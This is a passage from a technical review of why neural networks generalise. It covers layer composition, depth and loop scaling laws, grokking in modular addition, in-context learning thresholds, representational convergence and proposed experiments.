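This does not show that easy words need less of the computation that matters for abstraction, because the model guesses "the" before it has much information, and that guess is sometimes right by default. Better evidence for separate stages comes from multiple-choice questions, where the valid answers A to D became the top-ranked predictions in the first half of the model and the choice among them came later. Gupta and colleagues tested this by inserting a vector from a different task, which asked whether a text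 was positive or negative. When they inserted it in an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they inserted it later, the model answered "positive" or "negative". This suggests at least two stages, first finding the kind of answer and then choosing one.

### Why loss falls with depth

If each new layer added a new level of abstraction, the benefit of extra layers should depend on how many levels the data contain. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found a simpler pattern. They separated the effects of width $m$, depth $\ell$ and the amount of data $D$ on the loss:

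$$L=L_0+A\,m^{-a}+B\,\ell^{-b}+C\,D^{-c}.$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and $A$, $B$, $C$ and the three exponents are constants. Fitting the formula to about 200 language models from an earlier study gave a depth exponent $b$ of $1.2 \pm 0.3$. The part of the loss that depends on depth is therefore roughly proportional to $1/\ell$, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves it.

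Averaging would give this result. If each layer estimates the same correction with independent errors, the average of $\ell$ estimates has a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt\ell$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so this part of the loss falls as $1/\ell$. If layers instead took small steps along a smooth path, each step would have an error of about $1/\ell^2$. Independent errors from $\ell$ steps would add up to about $\sqrt\ell/\ell^2=1/\ell^{1.5}$. This part of the loss would then fall as $1/\ell^3$, so doubling the depth would reduce it to an eighth.

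The way vectors changed inside the models also looked more like averaging. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the vector by nearly a right angle, while the middle layers each turned it by a similar small angle for 99.6% of tokens. Deeper models turned it less per layer, and successive changes pointed in largely unrelated directions, unlike steps along a smooth path. This is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' finding that predictions of easy words settle early, because the top prediction can stay the same while the vector keeps turning.

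The exponent alone does not prove that layers average. Liu and colleagues trained small networks to imitate deeper ones and found that smooth refinement can also give an exponent near 1 if training is incomplete, especially when the correct predictions are sharply peaked. They argue that this is unlikely to explain the exponent in language models, but acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. The loss is also averaged over ordinary text, so if only one token in a hundred required several steps of reasoning, composition on those tokens would hardly affect the curve.

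### Multi-step answers within one prediction

Direct evidence of composition comes from following particular concepts instead of measuring whole layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The researchers replaced parts of the model with an approximate copy built from 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas, to trace which features activated which others. They then tested their explanation by changing the features in the original model.

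For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the state as an intermediate step, though a more direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the answer.

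A model can use the same arithmetic feature in many tasks. One feature became active when the model had to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It helped with $36+59$, a table of astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implied a starting point of 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. In $(4+5)\times3$, the features for $4+5$ supplied 9 as an intermediate result, although on their own they would have led the model to answer "9".

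This is the best evidence in this area for the layered account of general abilities, because a part the model learned once helps with tasks that look nothing alike. But we can't infer from it how common such circuits are, because the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

### The most transferable layers are in the middle

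The last layer of a language model usually does not hold the most general representation, which suggests that abstraction does not increase with every layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested the vectors from each layer on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, with average gains of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle.

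The training objective seems to be the reason. A language model has to turn what it has worked out into one next token, and the last layers specialise in this. Skean and colleagues found no such peak in four of the five image models they tested. Accuracy in those four kept rising up to the last layer. The exception was a model trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token.

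Middle layers also depend less on the language of the text. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude in English, French and Chinese for the opposite of "small", and many of the same features were active in all three. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. Features in the first and last layers were much more specific to one language. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that in multilingual models, representations of different languages became more alike until about three quarters of the way through the layers and then diverged.

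These results fit the idea that the first part of a model builds abstract representations and the last part turns them back into words. They show where general information is available, but not whether each layer built it from the concepts in the previous layer.

### Using the same layers again

A model can also carry out more steps without more layers. A looped model does this by passing its vectors through the same block of layers several times. If each level of abstraction required different weights, looping should add little.

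Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what it adds. All their main models performed 20 layer computations per token, but some reused a block two, four or eight times. From 116 training runs, they estimated the size of an ordinary model that would reach the same loss on the same amount of data:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=N_{\text{once}}+r^{\,0.46}N_{\text{rec}}.$$

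Here $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters outside the loop, $N_{\text{rec}}$ the number inside it and $r$ the number of passes. The exponent would be 0 if repeating the block didn't help at all, and 1 if it helped as much as adding new layers. With four passes, the block is equivalent to one about 1.9 times its size. A looped model with 410 million parameters matches an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

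Having different weights in each layer is therefore useful, but more for some tasks than others. Schwethelm and colleagues report that, in earlier comparisons with equal computation, looped models did worse than ordinary models on loss and factual knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning tasks. This makes sense if storing facts requires parameters, while reasoning requires repeating the same few operations many times.

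In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that looped blocks tend to go through the same stages as an entire ordinary model and repeat them on every pass, so each pass is not simply a higher level of abstraction. In many models, the vectors also settled into a fixed cycle, after which another pass changes little. This may be one reason extra passes do not reliably improve answers, a problem that *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) addresses.

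Even ordinary models, trained to use each layer once, can benefit from repeating layers. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) searched for a sequence of layers to suit each mathematics question, skipping some layers and repeating others. Harder questions generally needed these changes more often. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) repeated the search on six models and found gains of 31 to 68 percentage points. However, these figures count a question as solvable if any sequence the search found gives the right answer. This can reward luck, as can picking the best of many random weight changes, so the gains are an upper limit on what a model could achieve without knowing the answer.

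### Writing out the intermediate steps

Written reasoning also reuses the layers, but it passes the intermediate results through text. In one pass through a 64-layer model, no chain of computation can be longer than 64 layers, however long the prompt. But each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so after 1,000 tokens a chain can be up to 64,000 layers long. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that any sufficiently long serial reasoning in a transformer must therefore pass through the written text.

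Csordás and colleagues see writing out intermediate steps as a substitute for the composition they did not find inside the model. Writing "$4+5=9$" turns an intermediate result into an input, and choosing a definite token can remove small errors. But text is a limited form of memory, because the model has to express each result in tokens. The model may also not learn to write down steps that people usually leave out, such as the arithmetic in a scientific paper. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) describes looping as an attempt to get the same benefit while keeping the intermediate results as vectors.

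The success of written reasoning weakens the case for depth as the main source of general abilities, because a written proof can combine thousands of steps even if each pass through the layers handles only a few. But the model still needs useful concepts and operations for each step, and the Dallas and arithmetic examples suggest that it builds at least some of them across layers. Layered abstraction could therefore explain how a model forms these concepts and operations, while using them repeatedly lets it reason at length.

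### What layer-skipping tests can miss

Removing one layer is a poor test of a function that several layers share, because the model may be able to spare any one of them but not the whole group. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) compared ways of removing eight layers from a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text at once instead of writing it token by token. The model kept 94% of its original accuracy on school mathematics when the method avoided removing neighbouring layers, but only 40% when the method could remove consecutive layers.

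The size of a change also doesn't show how important it is. The concept of Texas may make up a small part of a vector and still determine the answer. A skipping test that measures the length of the whole change could easily miss it, and so could a linear map that predicts most of the vector correctly. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin creates another problem, because a model with two routes to an answer may still answer correctly after losing one of them.

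The depth score can also stay the same when a model composes. If the model finds the state and then its capital within the first half of its layers, and answers easier questions in those same layers, the score doesn't shift towards later layers. The score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it misses steps that help only with the current token. An unchanged score is therefore better evidence that a model doesn't use more layers for harder problems than that it doesn't compose.

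Skipping layers also tests only the finished model. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 openly available models and found that deeper ones tended to score higher, even after controlling for other aspects of size. A layer that seems redundant after training may have made training easier, but testing this requires training models of different shapes.

Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form a few groups, with composition between groups and averaging within them, which would reconcile the two kinds of evidence. They illustrate this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which Pythia-12B should complete with "Seattle". They scrambled the input for "The Space Needle" and restored one internal vector at a time. This helped in two separate groups of layers. The earlier group seemed to gather what the model had learned about the Space Needle, and the later one seemed to pick out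 the city. If most models work this way, they build abstractions in a handful of stages, and extra layers mainly make each stage more accurate.

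## When networks move from memorising to general rules

The arithmetic features in Claude show that a language model can use one method in many tasks, but not how it learned a method instead of memorising answers. In much smaller networks, researchers can follow the whole change from memorising answers to using a general method.

### Late generalisation in modular addition

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that a small network could fit all its training examples, do badly on new ones for thousands more training steps, and then suddenly get those right too. They called this grokking. The usual example is modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a clock face. On a clock with 17 hours, 9 + 12 = 4.

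*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) describes one such run. There are 289 possible sums on a 17-hour clock, and a two-layer network learned from 158 of them. After about 400 steps it got every training sum right. Its accuracy on the other sums passed 50% only after about 7,000 steps, and 90% after about 10,500.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out what a small transformer had learned when it grokked addition on a clock with 113 hours. As *Deep learning as program synthesis* recounts, the network places each number $n$ on a circle, at the angle $2\pi kn/p$, where $p$ is the number of hours and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the sine and cosine of this angle. Later parts of the network add the angles of the two inputs using identities such as

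$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

The output then gives every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is 1 if $c$ is correct.

A single circle barely separates neighbouring numbers. On the 17-hour clock with $k=1$, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.93. Adding the scores from a second circle with $k=5$ gives the correct answer 2, its neighbour 0.66, and every wrong answer less than 1.2. The network uses several frequencies, so the scores add up for the right answer and largely cancel for wrong ones.

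The training data contained only sums and their answers, so the network learned this method by itself. The circular pattern is absent from the weights while the network is memorising, and appears at about the time the network starts to generalise.

The change inside the network can be more gradual than the jump in accuracy. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* that the network's answer becomes correct only when the correct number's score exceeds the highest wrong score. If the general method slowly gains strength, and most test sums need about the same strength to be answered correctly, accuracy jumps without any abrupt change in the weights.

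### Why the general method comes late

One explanation is that weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights after the training errors have gone, gradually favours the circuit that needs less weight. Memorising needs more weight for every extra sum, while the trigonometric method needs the same amount for 158 sums as for 289. Weight decay removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of each weight per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, so the switch to the trigonometric method takes on the order of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. Halving the weight decay should roughly double the delay.

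Several studies support a role for weight decay in this task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) concludes that weight decay acts as a threshold for forming the circular pattern. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two stages after memorisation, in which weight decay removes leftover noise and refines the pattern to a few frequencies.

Another explanation is that training moves from fixed to learned features. The network first fits the data with its internal representations almost unchanged, which is enough to memorise, and later develops representations that suit the task. Large initial weights encourage this sequence. According to *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), a network that starts with large weights fits its training set quickly, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until the network generalises.

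Pracher and colleagues connect the two explanations. Weight decay keeps pulling the outputs towards zero, so some training error remains even when every answer is correct. For a two-layer ReLU network with fixed features, the share of each component of the target that remains as error is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda+2\lambda},$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how easily the current features let training adjust that component. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a component with $\Lambda=1$ keeps an error of 2%, and one with $\Lambda=0.02$ keeps an error of 50%. The components that the current features represent worst keep the largest errors, and those errors drive the growth of better features. Pracher and colleagues trained networks on a grid of 84 by 90 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The delay shrank in proportion to the product of the two, as predicted. Too much weight decay prevented generalisation,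 and even more prevented the network from fitting the training data.

This timing does not prove that feature learning causes the delay. Pracher and colleagues cite linear models with fixed features that also grok, after a delay that follows the same rule.

A general rule may also come late simply because it is slower to learn. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, built a model in which one input always reveals the correct label, but its value is tiny, such as 0.01 or −0.01. Another 360 inputs are pure noise with a typical size of 1. With only 400 training examples, the noise happens to match the labels well enough for the model to fit most of them quickly. The weight on the useful input grows much more slowly, and making that input ten times weaker makes this growth take about ten times longer. The model eventually relies on the useful input and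 generalises without any weight decay. Adding weight decay of 0.001 stopped it from reaching 95% accuracy on new examples.

If the noise inputs outnumber the examples, the model can fit every label using those inputs alone. Training then has no error left to correct, so it stops strengthening the model's reliance on the useful input, and the model stays at chance on new examples. Here, spare parameters make fitting easier but prevent the model from learning the rule.

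Some models grok without weight decay and some without new internal representations, so grokking requires neither. In modular addition, however, the representations do change during the delay, and weight decay largely determines how long the delay lasts. Researchers have not settled on a single mechanism, and there may not be one, because any fast way to fit the data combined with a slower way to generalise can produce the same curve. Researchers usually test for the move to learned features by changing the scale of the network's output, but *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that this does not give comparable training runs with adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

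Grokking is also weaker evidence for a built-in bias toward simple rules than it first appears, because in the standard experiments the engineers penalised large weights during training.

### Learning a new task from the prompt

Large language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, given "sea: mer, sky: ciel, bread:", a model can follow the pattern of translating into French and answer "pain". In-context learning is closer to a general ability than modular addition is, because the model has to apply a learning procedure, not just a rule for one task.

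*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines when a transformer learns such a procedure. Each task was like a café with eight hidden prices, which could be negative. The prompt listed up to 16 example orders with slightly noisy totals, and the model had to predict the total of the next order. During training, the prompts always contained new examples, but the tasks came from a fixed set, as if the model kept returning to the same cafés.

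A model has two good strategies. It can memorise all the price lists, compare the totals in the prompt with each of them, and average the lists that match best, or it can work out the prices from the orders alone, using a standard method called ridge regression. Memorising needs fewer examples in a familiar café and gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. But in a new café, a model that memorises can only blend price lists from other cafés.

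With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved as if it had memorised them. With more tasks, it became much better at new ones. The clearest change came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training made the model more like the memorising strategy below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it. Even with 32,768 tasks, a standard run of 128 million prompts includes about 3,900 per task, so the model had not simply seen too little of each one. It also did better on new tasks than the best strategy based on blurred memories of the training tasks, so it was not using a strategy of that kind.

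The threshold varied with the size of the model and of the task:

| Transformer | Hidden numbers per task | Training tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 8 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| 8 layers | 8 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| 12 layers | 8 | about 16,384 |
| 12 layers | 16 | about 32,768 |
| 12 layers | 32 | about 65,536 |

Doubling how many hidden numbers there were roughly doubled the threshold, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that count. The model therefore did not need training tasks close to every task it might later be given.

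The range of tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers only on tasks whose hidden vectors lay within a certain angle of one direction. Once that angle reached about 120 degrees, the models could also solve tasks whose vectors lay outside it. The threshold was nearly the same for models with two, three and ten layers.

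### A race between two circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internal workings of a two-layer transformer to find out what sets such thresholds. The transformer read sequences drawn from an alphabet of ten symbols. In each sequence, a hidden rule set the probability of each symbol based on the one before it. The training sequences came from a fixed set of these rules.

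The general method here is to count what has followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. If the current symbol is D, and B has usually followed D so far, B is the best guess. The transformer's first layer marks each position with the symbol before it, and its second layer finds the positions marked D and reads off their symbols. The second layer needs the first layer's marks to do this, so this is a small example of composition across layers. But the circuit that memorises the rules also needs both layers, so depth by itself does not favour the general method.

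Gibson and colleagues found evidence of two thresholds in the number of rules. The general circuit takes about the same time to form however many rules there are, and below the lower threshold the network memorises the rules before the circuit forms. Between the thresholds, the general circuit forms first, but memorising still gives a lower training loss, so with enough further training the network switches to memorising. As the number of rules approaches the higher threshold, the general circuit lasts longer, about four times as long each time the remaining distance halves. Above the higher threshold, the network seems to lack the capacity to store the rules and keeps the general circuit.

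Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explained similar switches without looking at the weights. They assumed that training balances each strategy's loss against its complexity, much as the free-energy formula does. Memorising fits the training tasks better, but each added task makes it more complex, so it takes more training before its lower loss outweighs its complexity. With three adjustable constants, this model predicted the transformers' answers almost perfectly in three kinds of task. It also predicted that doubling the number of tasks would more than double the time before memorising takes over, and the experiments showed this trend.

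These results suggest that some thresholds depend on how long training lasts. A model that generalises just above a threshold might still memorise its tasks if trained for longer. Raventós and colleagues trained their small transformer four times as long and found the same threshold, but an even longer run could give a different one.

### How much the data explain

These experiments are good evidence that general abilities depend heavily on the data. The architecture, the optimiser and the number of training prompts stayed the same, and only the number of different tasks changed, yet the model switched from memorising to a method that worked on new tasks. Below the threshold, more data without more variety made the model worse at new tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) found the same contrast in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The training loss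 fell steadily with both 10 and 100 tasks, but the loss on new tasks rose with 10 and fell with 100.

But the data cannot be the whole explanation, because memorising the tasks gives the lowest training loss even above the threshold. Something else must keep the network from memorising them, perhaps limited capacity, the order in which circuits form, or a bias towards simpler solutions. Raventós and colleagues found that weight decay lowered the threshold, although it also made the predictions worse. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, presumably because it could then memorise more tasks. So extra parameters do not always make general methods more likely, even if they make training easier.

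It is also unclear how to apply the thresholds to language models, because nobody knows how to divide internet text into tasks and count them. In the regression experiments, the new tasks had the same form as the training tasks. The experiments show how a network can learn a general method for one kind of problem, but a language model has to handle many kinds, including combinations that may never have occurred in its training text.

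### Deep learning as a search for short programs

Furman thinks that what happens in grokking may be typical of deep learning. The argument starts from an ideal learner that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. This learner considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight, as in the Occam bound, so a program ten bits shorter counts about 1,000 times as much. In theory it can learn any pattern a computer can generate, but no computer can carry out the calculation. Furman hypothesises that gradient descent achieves something similar by building compact methods out of reusable parts.

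Modular addition is the clearest example of a network learning a general method. Furman also cites an image network that Olah and colleagues examined in 2020, in which a detector for dog heads combines the outputs of detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. These examples show that networks can learn general methods but, as Furman acknowledges, not that they always do.

In the discussion below the essay, one reader objected that a network is already a program, and that all networks of the same size are programs of the same length. They differ in the complexity of the function they compute, and a lookup table predicts just as well as a trigonometric method if both give the same answers everywhere. Furman replied that redundant or inactive parts let a large network run a much smaller "effective program". The mechanism also matters because two networks that compute the same function in different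 ways can respond differently to further training. But Furman concedes that an effective program is hard to define precisely, and without a definition, nobody can measure whether training prefers short ones.

A more serious objection is that gradient descent cannot find some short programs that Solomonoff's learner would find easily. Examples are parity and the pseudorandom number generators used in cryptography. If a training run could quickly learn to predict the output of these generators, it would break the encryption that relies on them. Furman accepts this and suggests that the share of parameter space each function occupies might be 80% of the explanation, with the rest depending on how training moves through that space.

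*Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a similar debate between Lucius, Kaarel and Dmitry, gives more weight to the path of training. Kaarel points out that evolution, which also searches by small changes, struggles to invent the wheel, even though the wheel is a simple idea. Dmitry argues that networks tend to learn the most efficient solution they can reach by modifying what they have already learned, and that this solution is often more modular than the shortest one. His view agrees better with the experiments on staircase functions and hierarchies, where networks learned complicated rules only if simpler parts were useful along the way. If Dmitry is right, the programs that training finds are short only compared with others it could have built up gradually.

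Networks seem to need other biases besides a preference for simplicity, at least when data are limited. The reader who called a network a program also noted that this preference is supposed to suit every field. In practice, the architecture also matters, and so does adding altered copies of the training images.

A researcher trained in program synthesis, the field that designs software to write programs, doubted that the hypothesis says anything surprising. The researcher asked what networks could be learning other than fairly simple solutions made of parts. Furman answered that many people still regard networks as curve-fitting devices whose weights mean nothing in particular. A weakness of the hypothesis is that almost any structure inside a network could count as a program. To be testable, it would have to predict which programs networks learn and which they do not.

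### Do capable models converge?

If training finds the underlying structure of the world, different models should represent the world in similar ways. Huh (2024), in *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, calls this the Platonic representation hypothesis. It predicts that models' representations become more alike as the models grow more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Huh proposes three causes. Fewer representations are suitable for a model that has to solve many tasks, a larger model is more likely to find a good one, and simplicity bias leads different models to the same one.

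Researchers test this by comparing which items two models treat as similar. Given 1,000 captioned photographs, for example, they find the ten photographs closest to each one according to an image model, and the ten captions closest to its caption according to a language model. If the two lists share two items on average, the alignment score is 20%, compared with about 1% by chance. Huh reports that such scores rise as models become larger and better.

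Later tests have narrowed the claim. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the score drops as the collection of images grows. The closest match to a duck may be any other bird in a small collection but is another duck in a very large one, so the two models have to agree on much finer details. Image and language models agreed about broad categories almost as well as two models of the same type, but less about the order within a category. Alignment also stopped rising for recent language models, even though they did better on reasoning tests.

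*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a critique that adjusts the scores to account for the similarity that randomly paired inputs would show. After this correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items largely stop rising with model size. The critique therefore narrows the convergence to agreement about which items are close neighbours.

Part of the disagreement comes from the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that alignment keeps rising for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, though it stays far below the alignment between two models of the same type. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. Correcting for this changed which models appeared most aligned and how alignment varied with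 size.

Image and language models come to share some structure, but the evidence does not show that they are approaching one common representation. Shared structure is also weak evidence for a simplicity bias, because photographs and texts describe the same world. Very different learners could learn from either kind of data that ducks resemble geese more than lorries.

### Tangled representations behind perfect outputs

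Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that a network can also produce perfect outputs from a disorderly internal representation. They call a representation fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled if it mixes unrelated concepts. For example, a network could draw a symmetrical face by learning the left and right halves separately. The picture would look right, but a change to one eye would not carry over to the other.

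Their experiment compared networks that each draw a single image. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the software made new variations of the networks behind them. The researchers used SGD to train other networks to produce the same pictures. The pictures matched, but the hidden units of the Picbreeder networks showed simple, regular patterns, while those of the SGD networks were fractured and entangled. They argue that similar disorder in large models would make it harder for the models to combine ideas in new ways or continue learning.

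This shows that a correct output does not guarantee an orderly method, but it is limited evidence about large models. A network that draws one picture never has to reuse its parts for another, so training does little to keep those parts separate. The two groups of networks also differed in more than the training algorithm, because Picbreeder's users explored freely instead of aiming for a fixed target.

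Transformers can learn to represent independent parts of their data separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains how much smaller this can make the representation. Suppose a text depends on five hidden factors that vary independently, each with three possible states. A table of all the combinations needs 243 probabilities, but a network that tracks each factor separately needs only ten numbers. Real concepts are rarely this independent, so the result shows that gradient descent can learn separate representations but doesn't show that it usually does.

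*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes correcting the disorder by adding a second loss that rewards internal patterns as regular as those in the Picbreeder networks. If this is the right approach, the ordinary loss alone does not favour orderly representations strongly enough.

Models' representations can converge and still be fractured, because alignment scores compare which items the models treat as similar, not how they compute that similarity. Two models could both place ducks next to geese, one by using a general concept of a bird and the other by using many separate rules. High alignment therefore cannot show that a model has learned a general method.

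## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Supporters of each explanation can point to networks that behave as it predicts, so researchers need experiments for which the explanations predict different results. Simon and colleagues note that deep learning experiments are unusually easy to design, but changing one part of training often changes others.

### What each account predicts

The table gives the predictions of each account in its strongest form. "Slack" includes the volume hypothesis. "Data" is the view that the training data determine what a network learns, so networks that reach the same loss learn much the same thing, whatever their architecture or optimiser. The rows on test error and transfer compare networks with equal training loss. A dash means there is no clear prediction, and bold marks the cells where predictions differ between accounts.

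| Change | Outcome | Simplicity | Slack | Layers | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different optimiser | Training success | – | same | – | – |
| Different optimiser | Test error | **changes** | **same** | – | **same** |
| Different optimiser | Transfer | **changes** | – | – | **same** |
| Weaker initial bias | Training success | – | same | – | – |
| Weaker initial bias | Test error | **rises** | **rises** | – | **same** |
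| Weaker initial bias | Transfer | **gets worse** | – | – | **same** |
| More width | Training success | – | easier | – | – |
| More width | Test error | **same** | **falls** | **same** | **same** |
| More width | Transfer | same | – | same | same |
| More depth | Training success | – | same | – | – |
| More depth | Test error | **same** | **same** | **falls if data are hierarchical** | **same** |
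| More depth | Transfer | **same** | – | **improves if data are hierarchical** | **same** |
| More hierarchy in the data | Training success | – | same | – | – |
| More hierarchy in the data | Test error | **same if the rule is no longer** | – | **depends on depth** | **changes equally at all depths** |
| More hierarchy in the data | Transfer | **same if the rule is no longer** | – | **improves in deep networks** | **improves at all depths** |

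Only the slack account makes a firm prediction about whether training succeeds, so testing this can refute that account but can't support the others. Varying both the network's depth and how hierarchical the data is would be more informative, because only the layering account predicts that extra layers help with hierarchical data but not with other data.

Defenders of an explanation could weaken some of these predictions. For example, someone who thinks the simplicity bias comes entirely from the architecture would expect a new optimiser to change little. The experiments in the optimiser rows therefore test both where the bias comes from and whether it matters.

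### Why one change is rarely just one

The number of weights in a transformer layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. A fair comparison of depth and width has to keep the total fixed, for example by using four times as many layers of half the width.

Depth also changes the initial bias, because extra layers push random tanh networks towards complex functions and random ReLU networks towards constant ones. Researchers could compensate by adjusting the initial weights until untrained networks of every depth compute equally complex functions. But larger initial weights can keep a network's internal representations nearly fixed during training, so researchers would have to check that these representations change by similar amounts at every depth.

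Experiments that compare optimisers need to tune each one separately. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two training runs of a billion-parameter model that differed only in peak learning rate. The run at 0.0005 stayed clearly ahead of the run at 0.0002. In a comparison of two optimisers, a gap like this could easily be mistaken for a difference between them. To avoid this, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compares 11 optimisers, each at its best settings.

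Models with different losses are hard to compare, because a model with a lower loss tends to do better at most tasks. Researchers can stop the better model early to match the losses, but then it has had less training. Matching can also hide part of an optimiser's advantage, as it may have done in the first guess-and-check experiments. Comparing whole curves of transfer against loss throughout training is safer.

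### Equal loss, different abilities

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated text from an artificial grammar so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, 3.196. They trained two transformers of the same design, one normally and one with an added objective meant to make it worse at other tasks. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify hidden grammatical symbols.

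| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table predicted the text perfectly but was the worst starting point for both tasks. Low loss therefore doesn't guarantee useful representations, and ordinary training must tend to produce them for some other reason.

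Liu and colleagues suggest that the reason is flatness. Even a perfect language model cannot predict every next token with certainty, so random batches keep moving its weights after the loss has stopped falling. They proved that, under certain conditions, this movement leads SGD towards flatter solutions. In their experiments, the normal model was flatter than the deliberately impaired one, and larger models were flatter and transferred better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. These results support a combination of implicit regularisation and slack, since a larger network can represent the smaller one's solutions and possibly flatter ones too. But the tasks were artificial, and real language models are not yet close to the lowest possible loss.

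A later experiment found a similar effect in more realistic models. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that suit every source of training data, such as code and mathematics, instead of only the average across sources. Their method takes a series of small steps on different batches and treats the total movement as the gradient. Each step starts where the previous one ended, which favours weights at which different batches produce similar gradients.

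With 3 billion parameters, the Nexus model reached a pretraining loss of 1.602, compared with 1.606 for AdamW, a standard version of Adam. Its accuracy was 59% on the GSM8K word problems, compared with 44% for AdamW, and 40% on competition mathematics, compared with 32%. It did no better on two of the eight tests and was about 3 points worse on a set of science questions. Strengthening the effect while the loss stayed almost the same raised average accuracy from 38.2% to 40.2%, which makes a lucky run a less likely explanation. When the effect was made even stronger, the loss rose and accuracy fell.

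These results count against the strongest form of the data-centred account, because the two models had the same data. They don't show that the better solution was simpler, or that all optimisers differ in this way. In the same study, Muon improved average accuracy by 2.3 points over AdamW, but it also lowered the loss by 0.029, which Chen and colleagues consider the main reason for the improvement.

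### The case for the data

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the data-centred account. It uses more than 6,000 saved versions of language models to study how loss on ordinary text relates to loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training data shifted this relationship substantially. Changing the model's size had little effect, as did replacing a transformer with Mamba, a design that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

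One comparison shows how much the training data matter. A Mamba model trained on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, had a lower average loss on ordinary text than one trained on educational web pages (3.41 compared with 3.63), but a much higher average loss on the test questions (4.70 compared with 3.88).

The evidence on optimisers is weaker. Most runs with Adam failed to converge, so the researchers excluded them and compared only different settings of AdamW. A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability. In the Nexus experiment, a 15-point gain on word problems came with a fall of only 0.032 in the loss on those problems. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat the transformer and Mamba as closely matched, but when both were trained on the same educational data and had the same loss on that kind of text, their average losses on the test questions were 4.04 and 3.88.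 The two studies used different tests, so these gaps are not directly comparable, but curves of loss against loss are too coarse to rule out important differences in ability.

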